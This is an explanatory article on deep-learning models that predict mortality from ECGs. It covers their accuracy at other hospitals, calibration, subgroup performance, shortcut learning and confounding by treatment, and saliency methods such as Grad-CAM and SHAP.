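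Giving cardiologists and the model the same information shows which predicts death better from an ECG. But doctors don't normally predict death from an ECG alone, so this comparison doesn't show whether the model would help a hospital. A cardiologist who already knows that a patient has advanced cancer may learn nothing from a high score. A second comparison should therefore let doctors use the information they would have in practice, including the patient's history and a conversation with the patient.

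The test closest to real use compares doctors who have the model with doctors who don't. Randomly assigning whether the doctor sees the score for each patient would remove the problem of the second look. The study should report sensitivity and specificity separately, because help can improve one while worsening the other. The review *Use of prehospital early warning scores to predict short‐term mortality* gives an example without AI. Ambulance staff relying on their own judgement had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 94% for critical illness, and adding a simple bedside score caught more cases but lowered the specificity. Even a clear gain in both would show only that doctors' forecasts had improved. A randomised trial in Taiwan has looked at what happens to the patients.

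Such a study also needs many more doctors. Showing three cardiologists 401 pairs gives a fairly precise estimate of how well those three do, but not of how well cardiologists do in general. In the second round of the ECG survey, the best and worst readers were 25 points apart, so replacing one of them could have changed the result considerably.

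## Does the accuracy hold in other hospitals and countries?

Geisinger tested its ECG network only on its own patients, so evidence on whether such forecasts work elsewhere must come from later models. For their 2026 review, Musa and Musa screened 512 records and kept thirteen studies from the United States, Canada, Taiwan, Switzerland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Brazil. Together the studies cover about 5.9 million patients, but that total probably includes some people twice because two of the largest studies used data from the same Taiwanese hospital network.

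In eight of the studies, the models predicted death over periods of up to a year, with AUCs or C-indexes from 0.707 to 0.894. The highest figure comes from general hospital patients in Taiwan and the lowest from high-risk surgical patients in Basel. Musa and Musa did not average the results, because the patients, outcomes and measures differed too much.

Eight of the thirteen studies were rated at low risk of bias on a standard checklist, three at unclear risk and two at high risk. The two high-risk studies were small, with 305 and 1,007 patients. Reporting was less complete than these ratings suggest. Every study gave an AUC or a C-index, but some left out calibration, and most gave no measure of whether using the model would lead to better decisions. A low risk of bias means that a study measured accuracy carefully in its own patients, but accuracy may still differ at another hospital.

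### What happens when a model moves

For models with a test on outside patients, the review gives these results for death:

| Model | Forecast | AUC or C-index at home | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-Service General Hospital, Taiwan | Death within a year | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| ECG-MACE, Taiwan | Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| ECG-surv, Taiwan | Death within a year | 0.860 | 0.813 |
| PreOpNet, United States | Death within 30 days of a procedure | 0.83 | 0.79, 0.75 and 0.707 |
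| SEER, United States | Cardiovascular death within five years | 0.83 | 0.83 and 0.78 |
| AIRE, Boston data | Death at any point in follow-up | 0.775 | 0.638 to 0.773 |

SEER scored as well at one outside hospital as it did where it was developed. In every other outside test, the models scored lower, usually by 0.03 to 0.08. Most still ranked outside patients well, but a hospital that installs one should expect less than the original score.

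Musa and Musa attribute the gap between 0.707 and 0.894 to differences in setting rather than inconsistent models. The 0.707 is the Basel score of PreOpNet, which reads a patient's ECG before a procedure. PreOpNet had scored 0.83 for the same outcome where its developers built it. That complicates the explanation, because forecasting death after surgery is not always as hard as the Basel figure suggests. But the Basel study included only high-risk patients, who are harder to tell apart, so Musa and Musa are at least partly right.

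### AIRE in Boston, Brazil and Britain

AIRE, the AI-ECG risk estimator from Imperial College London, is one of the most widely tested. Sau, Pastika and colleagues developed it on 1,163,401 ECGs from 189,539 patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for mortality and cardiovascular risk estimation*, 2024). It uses eight of the twelve leads. The other four can be calculated from leads I and II (lead III, for example, is II minus I), so they would add no information.

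AIRE gives a survival curve rather than a single score. The curve shows the patient's predicted chance of being alive at a series of times up to ten years after the ECG. A model of this kind divides the follow-up into intervals and estimates the chance that a patient who is alive at the start of each interval will be alive at the end. If the intervals are years and the estimates are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, predicted survival is 98% after one year, 95% after two (0.98 × 0.97) and 90% after three (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95).

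This design can also use the incomplete records that Geisinger left out. If a man moves away after two years, the training program counts him as a survivor of the first two intervals and ignores him in the third.

AIRE's C-index in Boston was 0.775. To see what the ECG contributed, the team compared AIRE with a combination of demographic data, conventional risk factors and risk scores, which reached 0.759. AIRE's output combined with age, sex and four standard ECG measurements reached 0.794, so it put 35 more of every 1,000 pairs in the right order than the combination without AIRE did.

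The results outside Boston varied a lot:

| Patients | C-index |
|---|---|
| Brazilians with heart disease from Chagas, a parasitic infection | 0.773 |
| Brazilian primary care patients | 0.762 |
| Brazilian civil servants who volunteered for a study | 0.713 |
| British volunteers in the UK Biobank study | 0.638 |

AIRE did almost as well in Brazilian heart patients as it had in Boston, but much worse in British volunteers. People's health seems to matter more than their country. Both volunteer figures come from a version that the team had retrained on Brazilian primary care ECGs to suit healthier people. Retraining raised the C-index in primary care from 0.762 to 0.802, but accuracy still dropped among the volunteers.

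Guessing gives a C-index of 0.5. AIRE beat that by 0.275 in Boston but by only 0.138 in the UK Biobank, about half as much. Musa and Musa credit AIRE with a geographic reach rarely achieved in this field. That description fits the results for the two groups of Brazilian patients but overstates those for the British volunteers.

### "Correct in 78% of cases"

Rey described the same result differently in Imperial's press release, *AI model can predict health risks, including early death, from ECGs*, writing that AIRE correctly identified the risk of death over the following ten years "in 78% of cases". The 78% appears to be the C-index of 0.775, rounded up.

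In "correct in 78% of cases", the "cases" are the pairs of patients that a C-index counts. But a patient who hears the phrase will probably think a forecast of early death has a 78% chance of being right.

Rey also reports that the researchers think unknowable factors, such as later treatment, could have influenced the cases where the model was wrong. But the model can also rank a pair of patients in the wrong order when both forecasts are right, because a patient with a 2% risk will sometimes die before one with a 3% risk.

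### How much of the accuracy is age?

AIRE is a single design trained on data from one hospital. In *A Closer Look at Mortality Risk Prediction from Electrocardiograms*, an earlier version of the Cava Lab benchmark, Lukyanenko, Mayourian and colleagues (2024) built 554 models to compare designs and places. They trained the models on two public datasets, one from primary care in Brazil and one from Beth Israel Deaconess, then applied the best design to patients at Boston Children's Hospital, many of whom had been born with heart defects.

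| | Brazil, primary care | Beth Israel Deaconess | Boston Children's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs | 233,647 | 785,035 | 181,976 |
| Average age | 51 | 64 | 13 |
| ECGs followed by death within a year | 1.2% | 14.8% | 0.9% |
| C-index with trace, age and sex | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Age accounts for most of the model's score in Brazil, where it seems to work best. The best model using only age and sex reached a C-index of 0.79 in Brazil and 0.66 at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Adding the ECG trace raised the score by 0.03 in Brazil and 0.12 in Boston. In the Brazilian data, the patients who died were on average 20 years older than the others (70 against 50), so age alone ranked most pairs of patients correctly. At Beth Israel Deaconess the gap was 11 years (73 against 61), which left more room for the trace to improve the prediction. The ECG machine's own standard measurements could provide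 some of that improvement, as adding them to age and sex raised the C-index there from 0.66 to 0.73.

When Lukyanenko and colleagues tested models at sites other than the ones where they were trained, the C-index fell by 0.03 to 0.24. The networks trained at Beth Israel Deaconess still scored 0.75 at the children's hospital, but the children's hospital network lost 0.24 on the Brazilian primary care patients. If that loss is measured from its home score of 0.76, it scored about 0.52, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

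A formula that used only age and sex, fitted to the Beth Israel Deaconess patients, scored 0.79 in Brazil. A network that was trained on the Brazilian ECGs and did not use age or sex got the same score. For a Brazilian clinic, the formula would have been as accurate as the network and far easier to check. Such comparisons are not routine. Lukyanenko and colleagues found fourteen studies from 2019 to 2024 that had trained on more than 25,000 ECGs, and fewer than half explicitly compared their models with something simpler.

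The best way to train a model also varied by location. Some of the models in the comparison were trained to predict death within one, two, five or ten years. Training on longer periods tended to give a better C-index in Brazil but a worse one at Beth Israel Deaconess. Choosing the best period for one hospital could therefore make a model less accurate at another.

A flag can also be much less useful in one place than another, even when the C-index is similar. Lukyanenko and colleagues report a measure that is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over the possible thresholds. For death within a year, it was 0.45 at Beth Israel Deaconess and 0.07 in Brazil. Each figure is several times the local death rate, so the flags are informative in both places. But most of the Brazilian patients flagged by such a model would still be alive a year later.

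### Does pretraining help?

Pretraining might help models stay accurate in other hospitals and countries. The network first learns general features of ECGs from a large collection, for example by filling in hidden stretches of the trace, and researchers then adapt it to a particular forecast. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) compared eight pretrained networks with two trained from scratch, on 26 tasks from twelve public datasets.

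None of the eight pretrained networks did significantly better than S4, a network trained from scratch, on the group of emergency and acute care tasks that included predicting death. S4 has 2.2 million weights, while four of the pretrained networks have more than 85 million. S4's average AUC for death was 0.874, up from 0.816 in earlier work, but this average covers several time frames, so it isn't comparable with the AUCs for death within a year. Death within a shorter period is often easier to predict. For example, the Alberta network's AUC was 0.843 for death within 30 days and 0.812 within a year.

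These results are also weak evidence of accuracy in new hospitals. The data on deaths came from the public Beth Israel Deaconess collection, and pretraining for four of the eight networks had included ECGs from that collection. Sau and colleagues and Lukyanenko and colleagues also used data from this hospital, so any agreement among the three studies is partly based on the same patients.

Pretraining did reduce the need for labelled data when training sets were small, with the most efficient pretrained network matching S4 using as little as a ninth of the labelled examples. This could help a hospital that wants to adapt a model to its own patients but has few recorded deaths to train on. Al-Masud and colleagues still conclude that substantial gaps remain in predicting outcomes.

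### Why accuracy changes between places

Some of the drop would happen even if a model gave everybody's true risk. For example, a hospital might have 500 patients with a 40% risk of death and 500 with a 5% risk, so 200 of the first group and 25 of the second would die. A study of volunteers might have 500 people with a 2% risk and 500 with a 1% risk, of whom 10 and 5 would die. If a tie counts as half right, the AUC would be 0.75 in the hospital and 0.58 among the volunteers. It is lower among the volunteers because their risks are more alike, so which of them die depends more on chance. This probably explains much of AIRE's low score in the UK Biobank, where only 526 of the 42,386 volunteers died during follow-up.

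Recording equipment can also affect accuracy. Machines filter the signal differently and sample it at different rates, and a network that works directly on the voltages may respond to those differences. The Brazilian recordings that Lukyanenko and colleagues used lasted 7 to 10 seconds, at 400 readings a second, while those from Beth Israel Deaconess lasted 10 seconds, at 500 readings a second. The team had to convert the recordings to a common format before comparing models.

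*ECG-surv* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much the patients and the equipment each affect accuracy. The team trained a network at Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan, which recorded ECGs on GE machines, and tested it at Tri-Service General Hospital, which used Philips machines. The Tri-Service patients were also older, with an average age of 66 rather than 60. For comparison, the team fitted a simple model using age, sex and eight standard ECG measurements.

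| | Chang Gung | Tri-Service | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.860 | 0.813 | 0.047 |
| Simple model | 0.796 | 0.764 | 0.032 |

The simple model doesn't use the raw voltages, but it lost about two-thirds as much accuracy as the network. This suggests that the Tri-Service patients were harder to rank by any method. The network's extra loss of 0.015 could come from the Philips machines, but the study can't separate their effect from other differences between the hospitals. It is encouraging that the network kept about three-quarters of its lead over the simple model. A network that Tri-Service trained on its own patients reached 0.894, but it was tested on a different selection of people.

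What an ECG means depends partly on why it was done. A heart rate of 110 may be a sign of severe infection or blood loss in an emergency department, but in a clinic it may mean that the patient has just climbed the stairs. A network that learned from emergency patients to treat a fast heartbeat as dangerous would overestimate the danger in the clinic. UK Biobank volunteers are a more extreme case, since they had their ECGs for a research study, not because a doctor was worried about them.

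Hospitals also record deaths differently. The public Beth Israel Deaconess data include deaths only up to a year after a patient's last hospital visit, while Boston Children's used an internal database. If one of these sources misses more deaths than the other, a model will appear more accurate at one hospital than the other even if it ranks patients equally well at both.

### Right order, wrong risk

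A model's risk percentages can be badly wrong at a new hospital even if its AUC holds up. Suppose a model gives high-risk patients a 25% chance of dying within a year and low-risk patients a 5.3% chance. At the hospital where it was developed, 100 of 1,000 patients die within a year. At a new clinic where only 20 of 1,000 do, the model would overstate the risk, because even its lower figure is more than twice the clinic's overall death rate of 2%.

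| | Predicted risk | Deaths at home | Deaths at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| High group | 25% | 60 of 240 (25%) | 12 of 208 (5.8%) |
| Low group | 5.3% | 40 of 760 (5.3%) | 8 of 792 (1.0%) |

In both places, the model puts 60% of the patients who die and 20% of those who live in the high-risk group, so its sensitivity, specificity and AUC (0.70) are the same. But at the clinic it predicts about 94 deaths, and only 20 patients die. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, they will treat all 208 patients in the clinic's high-risk group. That group's true risk is 5.8%, so by the same threshold they should treat none of them.

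As with Geisinger's scores, multiplying the predicted odds of death by a constant is enough to correct the risks here. The constant is 0.18, the clinic's overall odds of death divided by the original hospital's. In practice, the clinic would first need a year of its own death records, and the error might not be the same for all patients. If the model overstated risk only in older patients, a single correction for everybody would leave their risks too high and make younger patients' risks too low.

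In Basel, PreOpNet's AUC dropped and it consistently predicted too much risk. The way a study presents its results can also hide poor calibration. The AIRE team divided each population into quarters by predicted risk and set new cut-offs for every dataset, so "high risk" in the UK Biobank means the top quarter of a healthy group. The survival curves of the four quarters can separate clearly even if every predicted risk is too high. But the team also reported calibration, and Musa and Musa name its study among those that did so correctly.

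### Sex, age and ethnicity

A model can also be less accurate for some groups of patients than for others in the same hospital. In the Boston test data, AIRE performed similarly in men and women and across the major ethnic groups, which is reassuring for that hospital, but there is little evidence from elsewhere. Musa and Musa give no results by sex, age or ethnicity in their tables, and they describe performance in ethnically diverse populations and in places with few resources as largely untested, since most of the studies come from the United States, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

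Lukyanenko and colleagues broke their results down by subgroup but did not find a sufficient explanation for the differences between sites.

A similar C-index for men and women doesn't guarantee that the model is equally well calibrated for both. In the Brazilian data, 4.7% of the men and 2.8% of the women died during follow-up. A model could rank patients by risk equally well within each sex and still give both sexes the same average risk, which would be too low for the men and too high for the women. Researchers need to report calibration separately for men and women to rule this out.

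Accuracy can also vary with patients' age. CHARGE-AF, an older formula that forecasts atrial fibrillation rather than death, had a C-index of 0.72 in people aged 45 to 54 but only 0.57 in those aged 85 to 90. ECG mortality models may not show the same pattern, but their C-index could easily be higher across all ages than within one age group. A doctor with an 85-year-old patient needs to know how well the model separates that patient from other 85-year-olds, which a C-index for adults of all ages doesn't measure.

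## What might the model be relying on?

An ECG mortality model that ranks patients well could be detecting findings that physicians already know, the patient's age and frailty, or heart disease that nobody has diagnosed yet. It could also be using shortcuts, such as the type of ECG machine, that correlate with death in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. A model can use all of these at once, and the mix affects whether a doctor learns anything new from a high score and whether that score would mean the same thing in another hospital.

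### Known ECG findings

For one of their five test groups, Raghunath and colleagues compared the ECGs that Geisinger's network had flagged with the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average heart rate (beats a minute) | 85 | 72 |
| Average QRS width (milliseconds) | 103 | 94 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Early extra beats from the ventricles | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Left bundle branch block (the pulse reaches the left ventricle late) | 5.3% | 1.6% |
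| Signs of poor blood supply | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Pacemaker | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| Acute heart attack | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Read as normal | 4.0% | 23.0% |

A network that had learned only what is in cardiology textbooks could produce a table much like this, because ordinary ECG findings carry information about risk. *Independent Prognostic Value of Single and Multiple Non-Specific 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Findings* reports that combinations of them predicted long-term cardiovascular death in healthy people without symptoms, independently of standard risk scores and without any AI.

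But the version of the network used for the table also received each patient's age and sex. Atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age, so a model that used only age would also flag more patients who have it.

Judging by the AUCs, known findings could explain most of the network's advantage over guessing. On ECGs with a full set of measurements, a model using only the 39 standard items reached an AUC of 0.772, and the network reached 0.822 from the trace alone. Guessing would give 0.5, so the standard items achieved about five-sixths of the network's advantage. This doesn't prove that the network uses them, because two models can have similar AUCs while ranking different pairs of patients correctly.

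The network can't be relying only on named abnormalities. ECGs a physician has read as normal should show no atrial fibrillation, bundle branch block or pacemaker, yet the network reached 0.805 on them from the trace alone. Those patients still differed in age and, within normal limits, in heart rate.

### Age and frailty

A network can estimate a patient's age from an ECG, and the estimate is informative even when it is wrong. In *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor* (2021), Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues developed such a network using ECGs from about 1.56 million Brazilian patients. Its estimate, the "ECG age", was off by 8.4 years on average in 218,169 patients kept out of training.

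The team then checked whether these errors were associated with death. After adjusting for actual age and sex, they found that patients whose ECG age was more than eight years above their real age died at 1.79 times the rate of those whose ECG age was about right. Patients whose ECG age was more than eight years too low died at 0.78 times that rate. So of two 60-year-old women with ECG ages of 72 and 61, the first has the higher risk.

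Nobody had trained this network on deaths, so the result suggests that signs of ageing in the trace carry information about survival beyond a patient's actual age. In a separate group of Brazilian civil servants, high blood pressure, diabetes, smoking and obesity all made an older ECG age more likely. But in the main group, adjusting for the first three left the hazard ratio at 1.79. Patients reported these conditions themselves, so the adjustment may have been incomplete.

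The pattern also appeared in normal ECGs, where an ECG age more than eight years too high was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.53. These patients' standard measurements were almost the same whether their ECG age was too high, too low or about right. Median heart rates, for example, were 70 or 71 beats a minute in all three groups. Lima and colleagues also showed three doctors 134 pairs of traces from patients of the same age. The doctors' majority verdict on which trace had the higher ECG age was not significantly better than guessing.

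ECG age could still reflect something peculiar to the hospital that supplied the training data. Panthalanickal Vijayakumar, Wilsgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Electrocardiogram derived heart age models agreement, accuracy and predictive ability*, tested this by running three networks on the ECGs of 7,108 people in a Norwegian population study. One network came from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota and two from a hospital in Utrecht. Each network's estimates correlated with real age at 0.71 to 0.73, but with the other networks' estimates at 0.86 to 0.88. If the estimates had only real age in common, they would correlate with one another at only about 0.52 (0.72 × 0.72). The three networks' estimates therefore largely agree on which people look old for their age.

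Panthalanickal Vijayakumar and colleagues conclude that the three networks recognise real patterns of cardiac ageing rather than artefacts of one dataset. That seems the most likely explanation, although two learned from the same hospital's patients, and a quirk of the Norwegian recordings could skew all three networks' results in the same way. The link with death was modest: when ECG age was about seven and a half years higher relative to real age, the death rate was 1.21 to 1.27 times as high.

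A network that predicts death could use both a patient's actual age and how old the heart appears on the ECG. The doctor learns nothing new if the network only works out that a patient is about 80, but may learn something if it detects that a 60-year-old's heart resembles an 80-year-old's. Geisinger's results suggest that the ECG doesn't reveal everything about age. Adding age and sex raised the AUC on normal ECGs from 0.805 to 0.841, twice the gain on the whole collection.

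### Heart disease not yet diagnosed

The most hopeful possibility is that the network detects disease early enough for doctors to treat it. *Real-world application of deep learning for ECG-based prediction of coronary artery disease* describes a network trained on 113,451 patients to predict who would need, within a year, a procedure to restore blood flow through narrowed heart arteries. The team tested it on 66,680 others, after excluding anyone with raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. This should have removed most patients already having a heart attack. About 2.6% of the patients in the study had the procedure, and the hazard ratio for those the network rated high-risk was 9.77.

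This suggests that an ECG can carry signs of artery disease before the disease is treated. But doctors decide who has the procedure, and they may already have suspected the disease in some of these patients when they ordered the ECG. And because this network learned to predict procedures, the study can't show that one trained on deaths uses the same signs.

More direct evidence comes from *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial in Taiwan of alerts based on an ECG mortality model. Among patients in the control group who had a normal rhythm and no history of atrial fibrillation, those with high scores from the model were more likely to develop it later. Among those with no history of heart failure, patients with high scores were also more likely to develop that later. Both results allow for age and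 sex.

Doctors in the control group did not receive the alerts, so a high score can't have prompted them to look harder for heart disease. Some of these patients may already have had the disease at the time of their ECG, and others may have developed it later. Either way, the score carried information about the heart that was missing from their medical history.

### Is the score a heart test?

In the same control group, high scores were also associated with death from cancer and from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, again after adjustment for age and sex. They were associated with death from heart attacks too. This pattern is expected from a model trained on deaths from any cause, and it makes biological sense because the heart reacts to illness elsewhere in the body.

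Of the patient features that the Taiwanese team examined, the AI score correlated most strongly with age, heart rate and the Modified Early Warning Score, a bedside score based on signs such as breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. The correlation with age appeared mainly among patients at relatively low risk, and the correlations with heart rate and the early warning score mainly among those at higher risk. The AI score therefore seems to partly reflect age in fairly healthy patients and how ill patients are at that moment in the sicker group.

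The team also tested whether they could predict the AI's high-risk label without using the ECG trace. They trained one model on patient characteristics, another on standard ECG features and a third on both, then measured how well each predicted which patients the AI would label high-risk. Any part of the label these models can predict reflects information the hospital already has. The rest might reflect an unknown sign of disease or noise, so the team separately compared how well the AI score and the other data predicted death within 90 days.

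This kind of analysis doesn't show what the network uses. A model that includes fever as an input might reproduce the network's high score because fever speeds up the heart, even though the network has no direct measurement of temperature.

The score is therefore closer to a general measure of illness than to a heart test, even though it comes from the heart's electrical activity. A doctor who responded to a high score by ordering only a heart ultrasound could miss an infection. If the patient is already being treated for advanced cancer, the score may only reflect the cancer, which the doctors already know about.

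### Shortcuts

A network can score well without detecting anything about the patient's body. Suppose a hospital records 500 ECGs in intensive care on one type of machine and 500 in its clinics on another. Within a year, 150 of the intensive care patients and 10 of the clinic patients die. A network that recognised only the machine would have an AUC of 0.76. At a hospital that used one type of machine everywhere, its AUC would drop to 0.5.

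*Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) uses a similar example with two scanner manufacturers. If it is far easier to tell the manufacturers apart than to see the disease, the model will tend to rely on the manufacturer instead. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem, cites real models for diagnosing pneumonia and dementia that depended on hospital identifiers or image quality.

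Geisinger's data had at least one feature that could have served as a shortcut. About half the files held 500 readings a second and the rest 250, so the team inserted the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring readings in the second group. The readings 2, 6, 4, for example, become 2, **4**, 6, **5**, 4, with the inserted values in bold. The filter (−1, 2, −1), which doubles each value and subtracts its two neighbours, gives exactly zero at every inserted value but usually not at real readings.

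A network could therefore learn to tell the two types of file apart with a single filter. This would help it predict death only if death rates differed, perhaps because one type came from earlier years or from wards with sicker patients. The preprint doesn't give the death rate for each type, so this is only a possibility.

Pacemakers are a less clear-cut case. They often leave thin vertical spikes on the trace, which a network can easily detect. Pacemakers were more than three times as common among flagged ECGs. A pacemaker is a real sign of heart disease, but the level of risk it indicates depends on who receives one. A hospital that implants pacemakers in fairly healthy people would have fewer deaths among its pacemaker patients than the network had learned to predict.

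Where and why an ECG is taken could also affect the trace. A patient shivering on a trolley produces a noisier recording than one resting in a clinic, and a network could learn to treat the noise as a sign of higher risk.

Tests at other hospitals provide some reassurance. The ECG-surv network kept about three-quarters of its lead over a simple model when it was tested on recordings from Philips machines instead of GE ones, so most of that lead can't have come from features specific to one manufacturer's machines. But this kind of test misses shortcuts that work at both hospitals. For example, if noisy recordings come from the sickest patients at both, a model that relies on noise will still predict well at the second hospital.

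Common shortcuts can also be hard to spot. For *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), researchers added static noise to ECGs from a public dataset, then looked for its influence on a network. One of their methods grouped the altered ECGs together, but the group did not stand out as unusual. The paper suggests this was because the noise was so common, at a rate of 50%.

### When treatment makes danger look safe

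A network can also learn a pattern that is true but dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, which comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

One system in the project learned if-then rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than those without it, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A doctor who used the rule to send these patients home would have deprived them of the care that lowered their risk.

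Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, but 20% would die without it. A model that gives them a 5% risk is accurate and well calibrated on past records. Changing the figure to 20% would make its test results worse. Testing it at another hospital wouldn't reveal that the low risk depends on intensive care if that hospital also gives asthmatic patients intensive care.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each input a weight. The team still chose logistic regression. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive treatment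 and so appeared to be at low risk.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate contribution from each of 46 facts about the patient, plus a few pairs of facts, and a doctor can view each contribution as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to be protective, perhaps because those patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can delete or redraw such a graph. In this case the readable model was at least as accurate as logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843.

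Caruana's later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), added a history of heart disease to the list of apparently protective conditions. He also pointed out that the original model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under usual care, but needs repair before doctors use it to decide what the care should be.

ECG models could have the same problem. In Geisinger's data, signs of an acute heart attack were only 1.6 times as common among flagged ECGs as among the rest, while atrial fibrillation was six times as common. This is possibly because patients with an obvious heart attack on their ECG are treated immediately, which lowers their death rate. The table doesn't show whether this is the reason, but if it is, a low score for such a patient would be reliable only if they received that treatment.

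The asthma error was easy to find because asthma was a single named input, and any doctor knew that it should not lower the risk. An ECG network has no such input, and no single graph that someone could delete to correct an error. A pattern that reflects treatment could be spread over thousands of voltages and many filters. Even if someone isolated it, doctors might not know whether it should raise or lower the risk.

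ECG researchers could still train a readable model on the standard ECG items for the same patients and check whether any dangerous finding appears to be protective. In the 1990s, this method revealed a fault in data that neural networks had also learned from. This check would catch only patterns that already have a name.

### Testing for shortcuts from the outside

Researchers can test for many shortcuts without knowing how the network works. One way is to remove the suspect feature from the data and retrain the network. To check whether file type mattered at Geisinger, for example, they could reduce every recording to 250 readings a second, so that no inserted values remained. If the AUC stayed the same, the network could predict equally well without the difference between files. A drop would be harder to interpret, because the discarded readings might also have contained real information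 about the heart.

The Geisinger team retrained its network on one lead at a time. The ten-second strips gave better forecasts than the 2.5-second ones, and all the leads together gave the best. One would expect this if the network uses the heart's rhythm. But it is little evidence about whether the network uses shortcuts, since the machine or ward can affect the signal in every lead.

Researchers can also compare only patients who are alike in the suspect feature. In the example with two machines, the shortcut gives an AUC of 0.76 across the hospital but exactly 0.5 within intensive care and within the clinics. Researchers could do the same for any feature hospitals record, including the machine, the year and the reason for the test. They could also match patients by heart rate to see how much accuracy remains without it. Geisinger's 401 pairs, matched for age and sex, can't be used for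 this because the team selected them by the network's own scores.

After adjustment for age and sex, an ECG score should barely predict deaths that have little to do with health, such as those of passengers in car crashes. If it predicted them as well as deaths from illness, the model would probably be picking up something about the records, such as which patients' deaths the registry captures. Such deaths are rare, so this test would need a very large dataset.

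When researchers claim that a model detects something specific, they can help test the claim by checking whether it also predicts unrelated deaths, such as those from cancer or sepsis. For a Swedish model of sudden cardiac death, researchers used deaths that did not involve an abnormal rhythm. Cancer and sepsis deaths don't work as a test for a model trained on deaths from any cause, because it is meant to predict them too.

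The most direct test for machine type is to record the same patients on two machines a few minutes apart and compare the scores. Any consistent difference must come from the machines, since the patients have hardly changed. But like the other tests, it works only for a feature someone already suspects.

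## What does highlighting parts of the trace reveal?

A saliency map marks the parts of a trace to which the network's score is most sensitive, so it could point to shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for. It is a post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the network has been trained. It usually looks like an ordinary ECG with some stretches coloured in, but what the colour means depends on the method.

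### Gradients, Grad-CAM and SHAP

Gradient saliency measures how much the score would change if one voltage changed slightly. For the reading at time t:

saliency(t) = |change in score ÷ small change in the voltage at t|

Suppose that raising one reading in the QRS complex by 0.01 millivolts raises the network's output by 0.002, while the same increase on a flat stretch raises it by 0.0001. The saliencies are 0.2 and 0.01 per millivolt, so the map colours the QRS reading 20 times as strongly. Saliency ignores the direction of the change, so a reading where the same increase lowers the output by 0.002 gets the same colour as the QRS reading.

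A gradient shows only how small changes to the trace affect the score, so it can miss the main reason a score is high. For example, a network's score might rise as the QRS widens to 140 milliseconds and then level off. If a patient's QRS lasts 160 milliseconds, making it slightly wider or narrower doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though the width is what raised it.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that uses the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer instead of the voltages. Each filter in that layer gives one output, A(t), for each stretch t of the trace. The program calculates how strongly the score responds to each filter, averages this over the whole trace to get a weight w, and adds up the results:

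map(t) = max(0, w₁A₁(t) + w₂A₂(t) + …)

For example, suppose a model has two filters with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Over the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave, the first filter gives 0, 4 and 1, and the second gives 1, 1 and 3. The weighted sums are −0.2, 1.8 and −0.1, so the map colours only the QRS complex, which has the only positive sum. The P and T waves lowered the score slightly, but on the map they look as if they had no effect.

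Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. If the last layer divides a ten-second strip into 40 stretches, each covers a quarter of a second, more than twice the width of a normal QRS complex. Even so, *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) describes Grad-CAM as the most popular method for ECG networks.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a forecast among the model's inputs. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff:

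share of an input = average of (forecast with the input − forecast without it)

The average covers every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk with no information about a patient, 16% from age alone, 20% from an ECG score alone and 30% from both. If age is added first, it adds 6 points and the ECG score adds 14. If the ECG score is added first, each adds 10. The average is 8 points for age and 12 for the ECG score, which add up to the 20-point difference between 10% and 30%.

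This works well for a few named inputs. With thousands of voltages, there are far too many orders to try, so programs approximate the average. They also have to replace a "missing" voltage with something, such as zero or a value from another patient's ECG, and the result depends on that choice.

### A highlighted QRS complex

Suppose a patient gets a high risk score and the map colours the QRS complex. The network might have responded to the complex's width, its height or a notch in it. It might also have used the timing, because QRS complexes mark the heartbeats and a network has to locate them to measure heart rate. The map could colour the same part of the trace in each case.

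A cardiologist would treat these possibilities differently. A wide QRS suggests that the electrical pulse is crossing the ventricles slowly, while closely spaced complexes may only mean that the patient has a fever. The map also doesn't show whether the complex raised the risk, unless the method keeps track of the sign. If a normal QRS lowered a score that was high for some other reason, gradient saliency would still colour the QRS.

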